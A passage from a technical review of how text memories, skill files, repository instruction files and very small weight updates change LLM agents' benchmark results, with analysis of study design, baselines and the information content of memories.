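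The choice of embeddings, which determines which passages the software finds, made a difference of 6.2 points. It also changed whether Mem0, a memory system that extracts facts from conversations, beat plain retrieval. On the 88 questions where a comparison was possible, Mem0 scored 72.7%, while plain retrieval scored 61.4% with MiniLM embeddings and 73.9% with OpenAI's. Mem0 also uses OpenAI embeddings, so its 11-point lead over retrieval with MiniLM probably came from better search and not from the extracted facts.

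Wang also had the model keep notes of up to 4,096 tokens, organized by topic and updated after every conversation. With these notes it answered 42% of questions correctly, which the paper compares with 47% for plain retrieval. The real gap is larger, because the notes were tested on only 100 questions, 70 of them about something the user had said in a single conversation. On those 70, the model scored 58.6% with the notes and 75.7% with plain retrieval. On the other 30, which combine facts from several conversations, it got only one right with the notes. Writing the notes took about 250 model calls per history, compared with none for plain retrieval.

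The choice of model mattered even more than the embeddings. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 14 points higher with the full history than with retrieved passages, while Claude Sonnet scored 31 points lower. In 188 of 300 cases, Sonnet replied that the information wasn't in the history, although it was. If a study had tested only one of these models, its conclusion about long contexts would have depended on which one.

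### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from different baselines. On the same tasks, an agent with a playbook can do better than one with no memory, as well as one given two copied transcripts, and worse than one allowed three attempts. Someone with no transcripts needs the comparison with no memory, while someone with a large archive needs the comparison with copied transcripts.

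The models also differ in ability. Ouyang and colleagues found that ReasoningBank's notes beat full transcripts on WebArena, but He and colleagues found that the notes lost to transcripts on five of six benchmarks. Ouyang's team used Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while He's team used a 4-billion-parameter model, which had to draw the lessons as well as apply them. On WebShop, every memory lowered that small model's score, while the playbooks of Pham and colleagues raised the scores of larger models.

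A small change in settings can have the same effect. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. On ALFWorld, one of the playbooks that Lin and colleagues tested raised a 7B model's success rate by 6.9 points at temperature 0 but lowered it by 16.0 points at temperature 0.3. With the same playbook, Qwen3-32B gained 19.4 points at temperature 0 and 23.0 points at temperature 0.3.

Some studies evaluate a single memory, while others evaluate the procedure that writes it. In the driving experiment, the memory TG-Mem wrote from the first practice set improved performance, but over all ten sets TG-Mem reduced performance on average. Both effects were statistically significant. Someone who already has the first memory and has tested it on new episodes can use it, but anyone who plans to run the procedure again should expect the average loss.

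## Do skill files written by people help more than those written by models?

*SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark for skill files, found that files curated by people raised the success rates of three leading agents by 18 to 25 points, while files the same agents wrote for themselves lowered them by 8 to 12. But the agents wrote their files before attempting the task, and often never opened them. In another study, files written by models that had first searched the web and practised worked nearly as well as the curated ones. On ordinary software work, public skill files made almost no difference.

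### What a skill file holds and how an agent finds it

The SKILL.md file in each skill folder starts with a name and a one-line description. The instructions follow, often with code examples. *SkillsBench* counts a package as a skill only if it explains how to do a whole class of tasks.

The task instructions never specify which skill to use, so the agent has to find the right one. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in the first version of the *SkillsBench* paper that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's, Codex, judge a skill's relevance from its name and description. In Google's Gemini CLI, the model has to call a tool to activate a skill.

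Agents often don't open a skill. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened one in 90% of its attempts in Gemini CLI, but in only 54% in OpenHands, an open-source alternative. In OpenHands, 53% of all its attempts succeeded, compared with 69% of those in which it opened a skill.

Most skill files are short. *SkillsBench* examined 767,000 public packages and found that the median SKILL.md has about 1,200 tokens, with the middle half ranging from 600 to 2,300. About half the benchmark's tasks come with two or three skills. If each SKILL.md is of median length, an agent that opens them all reads roughly 2,400 to 3,600 tokens.

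### What curated files add

The newest version of *SkillsBench* has 87 tasks, such as finding rivers at risk of flooding, building a pivot table in Excel or comparing hedge funds' official filings. Most would take a specialist one to four hours. A script checks the result, and the agent fails the task if it fails any check. The main experiment covers 18 combinations of a model and a harness (the software around the model). Each combination gets three attempts at each task with skills and three without.

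Curated files raised average success by 16.6 points, from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain ranged from 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 for GLM 5.1. The files are better described as "curated" than "human-written", because the contributors' checklist requires human authorship only for the task instructions. It requires the skills to be correct and useful beyond the one task.

The first version found almost the same average gain, 16.2 points, with older models and 84 tasks. Its gains by field ranged from 4.5 points in software engineering to 51.9 in healthcare, but these are less reliable because healthcare had only two tasks. The newest version uses eight broader fields, with gains of 9.7 to 28.8 points.

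The ten tasks with the largest gains account for 7.7 of the 16.6 points of average improvement. Those ten gained an average of 67 points, while the other 77 averaged about 10.

Success fell on 13 of the 87 tasks, but never by more than 7.4 percentage points, or 4 of 54 attempts, so many of these losses could be chance. In the first version, success fell on 16 of 84 tasks, once by 39 points. In the attempts the researchers examined, some files prescribed an unnecessarily heavy method, some led the agent away from a better approach it would have chosen, and some recommended a tool the agent couldn't debug.

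### Short files and exhaustive ones

*SkillsBench* also groups the tasks by the total length of their SKILL.md files:

| Length of files | Tasks | Without skills | With skills | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter | 22 | 37.6% | 56.6% | 19.0 |
| Second quarter | 22 | 19.8% | 41.2% | 21.5 |
| Next 45% | 38 | 39.3% | 53.8% | 14.5 |
| Longest 5% | 5 | 39.3% | 40.0% | 0.7 |

The longest files hardly helped, but only five tasks had files that long, and they may be tasks where no file would help. The longest files did worst in both versions, lowering success by 2.9 points in the first, but the order of the other groups differed between versions. In the first, the group with the second-longest files gained most, at 18.8 points.

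The number of skills shows a similar pattern. Tasks with one skill gained 18.0 points, those with two or three gained 19.0, and those with four or more gained 10.1. All of these figures compare different tasks, so isolating the effect of length would require giving agents shorter and longer files for the same task.

### Files written before any attempt

In the first version of the benchmark, Li, Chen and colleagues told agents to write one to five skill documents and then solve the task with them. The average success rate across five agents was 1.3 points lower than without skill documents. The results ranged from a gain of 1.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to a loss of 5.6 for GPT-5.2. Some documents gave advice too vague to be useful, such as "use pandas for data processing".

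The newest version splits the work into two sessions. In the first, the agent reads the task and writes skill files but is told not to solve the task. In the second, a fresh copy of the agent attempts the task with those files available.

| Agent | No files | Its own files | Curated files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
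| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Poor writing can't explain all of the loss. The researchers examined 12 attempts with Codex and Gemini CLI, and in 10 of them the agent never opened or mentioned its files. Unread files can't mislead an agent, so unless those attempts were unusual, something else in the set-up lowered the scores. Missing runs could account for at most 3 points of the loss.

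With Claude Code, the session for writing skill files and the session for solving the task shared one trial, and writing the files could keep the agent from completing the task. In one case, the agent correctly converted a 3D model while preparing its files. It saved the result only in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task, and the log ends before it finished writing the files.

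Other files did contain errors. One stated that the coordinates in a 3D scan were in millimetres, and both attempts that relied on it got the mass wrong by a factor of 1,000. The curated file gives the opposite warning. Whether this was an error is debatable, because the maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too.

### Files written after practice

In all of these tests, the models wrote from what they already knew and could see of the task, without feedback from an attempt. ACE, by contrast, learns from the results of its attempts. Yan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OPENSKILL*, tested something in between. Their system gets no feedback from the benchmark, so it writes its own tests:

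1. The agent searches the web for documentation and background knowledge, with the benchmark's name filtered out of its queries.
2. It writes between one and four skill files.
3. A separate model session writes tests based on facts from the web, such as the number of rows in a public dataset.
4. The agent attempts the task with its files, learns which tests failed and revises the files, for up to three rounds.

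Yan and colleagues used *SkillsBench* to compare OpenSkill with other ways of writing skills. These included Skill Creator, which is Anthropic's guide for writing and revising skills, and AutoSkill and Memento, which build on records of the agent's experience.

| Source of the files | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No files | 25.5% | 25.0% |
| Model, in one pass | 23.9% | 32.2% |
| Skill Creator | 34.7% | 29.2% |
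| AutoSkill | 24.7% | 11.2% |
| Memento | 30.1% | 15.6% |
| OpenSkill | 43.6% | 42.1% |
| Curated | 44.5% | 44.8% |

OpenSkill achieved 95% of the curated files' gain with Opus and 86% with GPT-5.2. But it wrote separate files for each test task after practising on that same task, so some of its gain may come from having partly solved the task in advance. The curated files had to suit a whole class of tasks. The result doesn't show that OpenSkill's files would work as well on a new task of the same kind.

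Drawing on experience was not enough to make files help GPT-5.2. With Memento, it scored 9 points below the agent without files, and with AutoSkill, 14 points below. Files written in one pass raised its score by 7.2 points in this table, but Li, Chen and colleagues had measured a loss of 5.6 points with the same model, so any general verdict on them is doubtful.

OpenSkill's own tests predicted the real outcome only roughly. They were right on 60.7% of 84 tasks, while always predicting failure would have been right on 51.2%.

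A further experiment with Opus 4.6 on SocialMaze, a test of social reasoning, measured the effects of web search and self-written tests separately. The agent scored 81.6% without any files and 74.5% with files written from prior knowledge alone. It scored 80.6% when it could also search the web, 80.8% with self-written tests instead, and 82.7% with both. On this benchmark, searching and testing mostly undid the harm of the model's first draft. With ten rounds of revision, the score fell to 78.0%.

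Models can also adapt existing skill files. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* reports that retrieving skills and refining them raised Opus 4.6's score from 57.7% to 65.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Refining a skill for a specific task worked well when the original was reasonably good and relevant.

### Public skills for software work

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 skills from a public marketplace, each on ten programming tasks in a real code repository. It ran each task with and without the skill on four combinations of model and harness, giving 3,920 pairs of runs. A command at the start of the prompt loaded the skill, so the agent couldn't overlook it.

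On average, agents passed 76.6% of the checks without a skill and 76.9% with one. This replaces the first version's result, in which Han and colleagues found an average gain of 1.2% and no improvement for 39 of 49 skills.

The near-zero average is surprising because a model wrote the tasks from the text of each skill, so that they would exercise what it teaches, and this should favor the skills. But the task descriptions also list the files to change and the criteria for success, which may already give the agent some of what it would have learned from the skill.

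Four skills had a significant positive effect, two had a significant negative one, and 92 had neither. About five of the 98 would look significant by chance alone, and no skill could have passed the Holm correction described earlier. With ten tasks per skill, the smallest p-value that the test can produce is

$$\frac{2}{2^{10}} \approx 0.002$$

and the correction requires 0.05/98, or about 0.0005. The study is therefore good evidence that the average effect is tiny, but weak evidence about most individual skills.

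The two largest effects look real because they had the same direction in all four combinations. A skill for Viper, a library that manages configuration settings, raised the score by 17.7 points. All 40 runs with the skill used the library, but only half of the runs without the skill did. In the other half, agents often wrote their own, less reliable code. A skill on asynchronous programming in Python lowered the score by 17.0 points.

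Another skill did harm even though it contained a suitable template. The task was to create four automation files in a folder called ci/, but the template's first line named a different folder. Claude Haiku 4.5 copied that location along with the rest and passed 2 of 16 checks, compared with all 16 without the skill.

Whether a skill helps also depends on what the agent already does. A skill for Vitest, a testing tool, raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by 41 points, largely because the model installed Vitest and ran the tests in all ten tasks with the skill, compared with four without it. The other three combinations already installed Vitest in nine or ten tasks without the skill, and did not consistently benefit from it.

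### Instruction files for a repository

Many software projects include a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md with instructions for coding agents. Unlike a skill, it goes into the agent's context for every task in the repository. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested such files with four agents on 138 tasks from 12 repositories. The developers' files average 641 words, or about 850 tokens. For comparison, each agent also wrote its own file after examining the repository.

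Compared with having no file, the developers' files raised success by 2.4 points on average and the agents' own files lowered it by 2 points, but neither change was statistically significant. The difference between the two kinds of file has a p-value of 0.038, which would not be significant after a Holm correction for the four comparisons made. On 300 further tasks from well-known repositories, model-written files lowered success by 0.5 points.

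Both kinds of file raised the cost of a task by more than 20% on average. The agents generally followed the instructions and so did more testing and exploring, which rarely changed the outcome. Gloaguen and colleagues found that repository overviews didn't help. They recommend that developers include only requirements that the agent wouldn't find elsewhere, such as unusual conventions.

The evidence on whether context files save time and tokens is mixed. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which they did. The review *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* and the paper by Gloaguen and colleagues under "null or conflicting" results.

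### Task choice, leaked solutions or missing knowledge

Task choice probably explains much of the difference between a gain of 16.6 points and one of 0.3. *SkillsBench* includes a task only if it is significantly easier with skills, and reviewers run agents with and without them before approving it. They accepted 87 of 400 submissions. The skills also have an average quality score of 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. The benchmark therefore measures how much a good file helps on tasks where people already expect it to help. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) proposes a more realistic test, in which agents choose from a library of installed skills and may also have memories of earlier work.

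A single task can strongly affect the average gain for a whole field. The newest version of *SkillsBench* includes a software task that wasn't in the first version and that went from 1.9% to 94.4% with skills. That task alone adds 5.8 points to the average gain over the 16 software tasks.

The choice of tasks can also bias a comparison against model-written files. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) uses 70 tasks from *SWE-Skills-Bench* that earlier researchers chose because agents did poorly on them both without skills and with self-written ones. A low score for self-written skills on those tasks would be weak evidence of how well they work on other tasks.

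Scoring also affects the results. *SkillsBench* gives no credit to a solution that fails even one check, so one missing detail can lower the score from 100% to 0%, while in *SWE-Skills-Bench* the same detail might change the score by a few points.

Leaked solutions are a less likely explanation for the curated files' gains, because *SkillsBench* forbids skills that contain expected outputs, values from the task or the exact commands that solve it, and an automated check looks for them. But some of the most successful files describe the exact file format that the test inspects, which tells the agent what the test will check without giving the answer. The clearest leak was in a model-written file for fixing a web page whose layout jumped around. The agent wrote the file inside the test environment and listed the faulty components and every element that the test checks. Claude Code solved the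 task every time with that file and never with the curated one, which gave only general guidance and measuring tools.

Missing or unused knowledge best explains the largest gains. In the flood task, agents without the curated skill improvised statistical methods and succeeded in 1.9% of attempts. The skill named the US Geological Survey's standard method and the functions for it, and success rose to 68.5%. Web search can supply some of this knowledge, and on software tasks Opus 4.6 scored 59.9% with OpenSkill's files and 38.8% with the curated ones. On manufacturing tasks, however, Opus scored zero with every kind of model-written file and 46.7% with the curated ones. The first version of the benchmark had only three manufacturing tasks, and GPT-5.2 failed them even with the curated files.

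## Why can so little text change results so much?

A few thousand tokens can change an agent's results because the model already has most of what a task requires. The text only has to supply the rest, which may be a missing fact or a reminder to use a method that the model knows but doesn't use reliably. These two explanations lead to different predictions.

### What each explanation predicts

| | Missing information | Existing ability |
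|---|---|---|
| Length | The gain grows with the number of separate facts the tasks need | A sentence or two may give the whole gain |
| Other tasks | The text helps only where the same facts hold | The text helps wherever the same method works |
| Other models | Any model that can apply the facts gains | Only models that have the ability gain |
| Stronger models | They still gain, unless they can find the facts themselves | They gain less, because they use the method unprompted |

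An agent's score without a memory doesn't show which explanation applies. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) makes this point about training. A model with a hidden ability and a model without it can start from the same score, and both can improve with more data. They differ in how much they have to learn, which the paper proposes to measure in bits. Bringing out a hidden ability may take very little data.

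### How much information fits in 3,000 tokens

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Each token is a choice from a fixed vocabulary, so for a model with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, one token carries at most

$$\log_2 131{,}072 = 17 \text{ bits}$$

A memory of 3,000 tokens therefore carries at most 51,000 bits, or about 6.4 kilobytes.

Only a random string of tokens would reach that limit, because ordinary text is easy to predict. For a particular model, the information in a text is

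$$I = -\sum_i \log_2 p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. The typical value is around one bit per token, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a study that the AI company published in September 2025. At that rate, 3,000 tokens hold about 3,000 bits, or 375 bytes. A memory full of unfamiliar names and settings would hold more, since the model couldn't guess them.

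Even three bits can be worth a lot, because they are enough to pick one of eight methods. Suppose one method solves 99% of a set of puzzles and the other seven solve 8% each. A model that picks at random solves

$$\frac{99 + 7 \times 8}{8} \approx 19\%$$

One stored line that names the right method raises this by 80 points to 99%, about the same gain GPT-4o got from its cheatsheet in the Game of 24. The text of the program in that cheatsheet takes up far more than three bits, but GPT-4o wrote it and could probably have predicted most of it after deciding to try every combination in code.

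### Why bits do not measure usefulness

The gain in this example comes from the difference between the methods' success rates. If all eight methods solved 20% of the puzzles, the same three bits would add nothing. Similarly, a memory of 3,000 random tokens would be useless even though it carried the full 51,000 bits.

Conversely, text that a model could easily have written itself can still change the model's behavior. The rule "do not refactor unrelated code" contains almost nothing new for a coding model, yet it helped in the study of rule files described earlier. Getting a single bit wrong, meaning one yes-or-no choice, can also do a lot of damage. The AppWorld rule to always give an answer had this kind of error, and the block of lessons containing it lowered Qwen3.8-27B's score by an estimated 31.8 points.

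A tiny memory can also produce a perfect score without any general skill, by storing the answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so each takes about 10 bits. The answers to a 30-question set take about 300 bits, which would fit in 18 tokens if each token carried as much information as possible.

Still, a shorter memory leaves less room to memorize the training tasks. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turn this idea into a guarantee for small changes to a model's weights. Suppose the change takes $C$ bits to describe and the researchers chose it using $m$ training tasks, with many attempts at each. With 95% probability, success on new tasks from the same source is lower than success on the training tasks by at most about

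$$\sqrt{\frac{C \ln 2 + 2 \ln C + \ln 40}{2m}}$$

The argument depends only on the description's length, so it should work for a text memory too. Guaranteeing a drop of no more than 10 points would require about 400 training tasks for a 3-bit memory, about 105,000 for a 3,000-bit memory, and about 1.8 million for a 51,000-bit memory. Pham and colleagues built their AppWorld playbooks from 90 tasks, far too few for any useful guarantee. A playbook may still work well on new tasks, but only testing it on such tasks can show that.

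### Gains in weaker and stronger models

If a memory mostly directs a model to its own abilities, very weak models should gain little. Suzgun and colleagues tested Dynamic Cheatsheet on two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. These are Haiku's scores, in percent:

| Version | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 10.0 | 0.0 | 43.4 |
| Empty memory | 26.7 | 13.3 | 41.9 |
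| Cumulative | 36.7 | 13.3 | 43.7 |
| With retrieval | 30.0 | 10.0 | 49.0 |

GPT-4o-mini did worse on AIME 2024 with either version of the cheatsheet than with the plain prompt, and it gained nothing on GPQA-Diamond. According to Suzgun and colleagues, this is because small models produce too few correct solutions to fill the memory with good strategies, and because they have trouble finding and applying what it contains.

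A model's size alone is a poor predictor of how much it gains from memory. With retrieval, Haiku scored 7.1 points above its empty-memory control on GPQA-Diamond, while the much larger GPT-4o only matched its control. Haiku's gain is uncertain, since its standard error is about 5 points.

Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, showed "minimal or inconsistent improvements". Suzgun and colleagues think that the models' solutions were too long and wordy to make good notes, and that the models' ability was too limited. The second reason is doubtful, because both models are much better at competition mathematics than GPT-4o. Reminders may have been less useful to them. The existing-ability explanation can explain small gains both in models too weak to use the advice and in models too strong to need it, so small gains alone are weak evidence for it.

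ACE gave more consistent results. Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiments with three other models, each of which attempted the tasks, drew the lessons and maintained its own playbook. The table shows scores without a memory and with a playbook from the training tasks:

| Model | AppWorld, normal tasks | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.7 → 76.2 | 70.7 → 78.3 | 67.5 → 85.5 |
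| GPT-OSS-120B | 54.8 → 61.3 | 66.6 → 73.8 | 71.5 → 88.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.9 → 66.7 | 73.5 → 81.0 | 73.0 → 84.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | – | 62.5 → 64.9 | – |

On FiNER, the first three models each gained between 7.2 and 7.6 points, although their starting scores differed by up to 7 points. This may be because they all lacked the same information about exactly how the benchmark applies its 139 labels. On AppWorld, GPT-5.1 gained less than half as much as DeepSeek-V3.1 from a similar starting score. It may have needed less guidance or written a worse playbook.

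Llama gained only 2.4 points on FiNER. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weaker models draw noisier lessons, but Llama also had to apply the lessons, so its small gain could come from poor lessons, poor application or both. In another test, they kept DeepSeek-V3.1 in the other roles and changed only the model that analyzed its attempts. DeepSeek scored 76.6 with GPT-OSS-120B's analysis, 78.3 with its own and 78.5 with GPT-5.1's. The choice of analyst made little difference among these three models.

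A better way to separate the explanations is to withhold the correct answers during learning. The notes can then contain little beyond the training questions and what the model works out from them, so any gain that remains comes mostly from abilities it already had. These are the gains in points:

| Model | FiNER, with answers | FiNER, without | Formula, with answers | Formula, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
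| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7.6 | 0.4 | 18.0 | 15.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7.2 | 3.1 | 17.0 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.5 | 4.7 | 11.5 | 3.5 |

DeepSeek and GPT-OSS kept most of their gain on Formula, so those playbooks mainly helped them use what they already knew. Their lost gain on FiNER is harder to interpret, because the answers may have supplied missing facts or shown the models which of their own methods worked. GPT-5.1 instead kept more of its gain on FiNER than on Formula. On the same benchmark, one model may lack the necessary knowledge while another has it but needs guidance on using it, although with one playbook per setting, chance could also explain some of the difference.

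Results from 2026 show that the strongest models can still gain a lot from text. In *SkillsBench*, three leading agents gained far more from curated skill files than the small Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did. These files often contain specialist methods that the agents didn't use unprompted, and a more capable model can make better use of them. Recorded web routines helped GPT-4 a lot on WebArena but did little for three models from 2025, which could probably already carry out the routines without them.

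### Notes passed between models

Suzgun and colleagues also gave small models larger models' cheatsheets, with mixed results. The small models sometimes stalled or got worse when they couldn't interpret or refine the strategies. Cao and colleagues had more success with ReMe, where a small model gained more from a larger model's notes than from its own. The larger model may have known more, or it may just have described the same experience more clearly.

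Notes can also help when they come from a weaker model. The short prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B improved GPT-4.1 mini's results about three-quarters as much as prompts written for GPT-4.1 mini itself. So useful notes don't always have to contain knowledge from a stronger model. The weaker model's practice must have supplied something useful, perhaps only a record of which approaches work on the task.

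### Learning with thirteen numbers

Very small changes to a model's weights can also have large effects, and the reasons partly overlap. Most of a model's weights are in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves such a matrix $W$ as it is and trains two much narrower matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product it adds:

$$W' = W + BA$$

The smallest version, called rank 1, trains about 3 million numbers in Llama 3.1 8B. Thinking Machines found that in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, it did as well as training all 8 billion weights.

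The company explains this by counting bits. In this kind of training, each attempt ends with a single score, which provides about one bit. A run with 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each therefore provides at most 320,000 bits. Earlier research found that networks can store about 2 bits per weight, so 3 million trained weights can store about 6 million bits. Supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce worked examples, can provide a bit per token, and large datasets exceed what a small LoRA can hold.

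Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with a method called TinyLoRA:

$$W' = W + U \Sigma M V^\top \quad \text{with} \quad M = v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + \dots + v_u P_u$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from $W$ and describe its strongest directions. The $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training changes only the numbers $v_i$, which different parts of the network can share. With 13 numbers of 16 bits each, the whole update takes 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

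Training just 13 numbers on scored attempts raised Qwen2.5-7B from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. Supervised training of the same 13 numbers on worked examples reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues argue that a worked example mixes useful steps with irrelevant detail, and such a small update can't store both, while a score shows directly which attempts to favor.

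The 15-point gain depends on the baseline. In a second experiment, Morris and colleagues took the untrained model's GSM8K score from another study, which had measured 88.2%. The model with 13 trained numbers scored 91.8%, so the gain there was 3.6 points. But the second experiment also included five harder tests, and the average over all six is more convincing:

| Model | Numbers trained | Average score | Retained share of full training's gain |
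|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0 | 32.7 | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 37.1 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 252 | 45.0 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | all | 48.0 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 40.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 50.1 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 196 | 53.2 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | all | 55.2 | 100% |

The larger model needed a smaller update, which makes sense if the update brings out abilities that larger models already have. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge is already in the weights and that training only changes the style of the answers, for example by making them longer. Llama 3 needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen to reach the same performance. Qwen's original training may have included similar problems, so it may already have had more of the needed abilities.

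Tiny updates can also work outside mathematics. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. Models with tiny updates reached 84% to 97% of the accuracy of models with ordinary LoRA updates. This accuracy includes what the untrained model could already do, so tiny updates produced a smaller share of the improvement from ordinary LoRA updates.

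A small update can still take a lot of work to find. Zhu and colleagues first trained the larger update, then trained the tiny one to imitate it. Training the tiny update directly gave about 10% lower rewards on mathematics. Morris and colleagues used 90,000 attempts at GSM8K problems (7,500 problems, four attempts at each, three passes) to set as few as 13 numbers. Text memories can also take a lot of work to produce. ACE processed 39 million tokens to write a playbook of about 13,600 tokens.

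*ELICIT* (2024) brought out a model's existing abilities without adding text to the prompt or changing the weights. It stores vectors, lists of numbers that represent a type of task inside the model, and feeds a suitable one back in when a new question arrives. Scores rose by an average of 11.4% over 20 tasks, and in some cases the method worked as well as putting 16 examples in the prompt.

### Lessons in place of a weight update

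*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Cai, Cai et al., 2025) follows the GRPO procedure but writes text instead of changing the model's weights. The model attempts each practice problem five times. When some attempts succeed and others fail, it compares them and writes down what made the difference. It then adds, edits, merges or deletes lessons in a shared list, which goes into the prompt for later problems.

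DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus went through 100 mathematics problems three times, at a cost of about $18, and ended up with 48 lessons. The instructions limit each lesson to 32 words, though some are longer, so the list has roughly 2,000 to 3,000 tokens. Cai and colleagues then tested the agent, which could run Python code, 32 times on each AIME question:

| Lessons in the prompt | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
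|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 | 67.9 |
| Written without practice | 79.8 | 67.3 |
| From practice, without correct answers | 80.7 | 68.9 |
| From practice, one attempt per problem | 80.4 | 69.3 |
| From practice, full method | 82.7 | 73.3 |

The second row is close to a filler control, because the model wrote the same number of lessons from what it already knew. Those lessons didn't help, so simply having a list of mathematical advice can't explain the gain.

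The lessons from practice are also mostly textbook advice, such as checking that a point lies on a line segment and not on its extension. What practice seems to have added is a choice of which advice to include. If the model could think of 1,000 such reminders, picking out 48 would take

$$\log_2 \binom{1000}{48} \approx 274 \text{ bits}$$

or about 34 bytes, which is close to the size of the 13-number update. The number 1,000 is only an assumption, but it shows how 48 familiar reminders can contain little information and still help.

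The method helped less capable models too, but far less than training did. Qwen3-32B, with its written reasoning turned off, rose from 29.1% to 33.5% on AIME 2024 and from 19.5% to 25.4% on AIME 2025. ReTool, a version of Qwen2.5-32B with weights trained for such problems, scored 67.0% and 49.3%, up from 29.6% and 23.1% before training. Cai and colleagues stress that DeepSeek with lessons outscored ReTool and similar models at a tiny fraction of the cost, but DeepSeek already outscored all of them without lessons.

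With lessons, the reasoning model QwQ-32B answered one fewer of 51 web research questions correctly, a drop from 27.5% to 25.5%. Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that the method requires a capable model, but a difference of one question is weak evidence for that.

### Where the comparison with weights fails

Text can supply facts that don't fit in a tiny weight update. At 17 bits per token, a 208-bit update can hold about 12 arbitrary tokens, which may be too few for one long file path. Experiments with very small updates therefore support the explanation that the model already had the ability, but they provide little evidence about memories made of local facts.

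A model can also learn more from an attempt by reading the transcript than by training on the score. In the reinforcement learning that Thinking Machines analyzed, each attempt provides about one bit of information. But a model that reads the transcript of a single failed attempt can copy the name of a missing field from an error message and use it on the next task. Training on scores alone might take many attempts to teach the same fact.

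A weight update affects every token the model writes and takes up no space in the prompt, while text in the prompt helps only if the model applies the relevant line at the right moment. This may partly explain why ReTool's training achieved so much more than a list of lessons did for a model of similar size.

However, text is easier to remove. ReTool, which was trained on mathematics, scored 18.3% on web research, while the model it started from scored 31.9%, so the training apparently made it worse at web research. An agent with a list of mathematics lessons can leave them out when it searches the web. People can also read the lessons, correct a false one or give the list to a different model, while the 13 numbers work only with the model that produced them.

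## What would a limit on memory size take away?

A cap of a few thousand tokens would only slightly reduce the performance of an agent that does one kind of task, provided the right lessons stay in the memory. It would reduce performance much more for an agent that has to recall many separate facts. Erasing the memory can hurt both kinds of agent, because it also removes short lessons that would fit under any cap. The damage depends on how many tasks the agent completes between erasures and how fast it relearns.

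### A cap on stored tokens

A cap on stored memory covers everything the agent keeps from one task to the next. Most of the helpful playbooks described earlier kept nearly all of their gain at a few thousand tokens, so a cap of that size might lower such an agent's score by only a few points. But each of those playbooks served a single benchmark. An agent that worked in ten fields under a 3,000-token cap would have room for two to four lessons per field.

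A limit on memory size would hurt recall of facts more than the use of learned procedures. A good procedure can help with many later tasks, whereas a stored fact helps only when a task needs that fact. In the *MemDelta* tests, GPT-4o-mini answered far fewer questions about past conversations from its own short notes than when the software could search the complete history. The model had to write its notes before it knew the questions.

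In *Forgetful but Faithful*, Alqithami (2025) varied the size of agents' memory stores directly and found no significant effect on coherence, goal completion, recall of social facts, privacy or cost efficiency (p > 0.27 for each). The study simulated groups of 15 agents in five kinds of scenario, such as a social gathering or a joint project, with stores of 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. Alqithami combined each size with six rules for what to delete when the store was full, and ran every combination with ten random seeds, for 300 runs in total.

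Alqithami explains that the software puts only a few retrieved memories into the prompt, however large the store is. The experiment therefore changed the amount of memory stored much more than the amount put into the prompt, so it can't show what limiting the amount in the prompt would do.

This study is also weak evidence about limits on stored memory. The agents completed only 6% to 8% of their goals, so any benefit from a larger store would have been hard to detect. Social recall was between 99% and 100%, partly because the measure counts only the social facts an agent mentioned. Deleting memories at random gave the best overall score, 0.635, which suggests that the choice of which memories to keep hardly affects the benchmark score.

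The paper's results table also omits one of the six rules, and its abstract contradicts the table. The abstract gives a hybrid deletion rule an overall score of about 0.911, while the table gives it 0.589. Goal completion makes up a quarter of the overall score, and the hybrid rule reached 6.9% on it. Even with perfect marks on everything else, its score could not exceed

$$0.25 \times 0.069 + 0.75 \approx 0.77$$

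so the figure in the abstract must be wrong.

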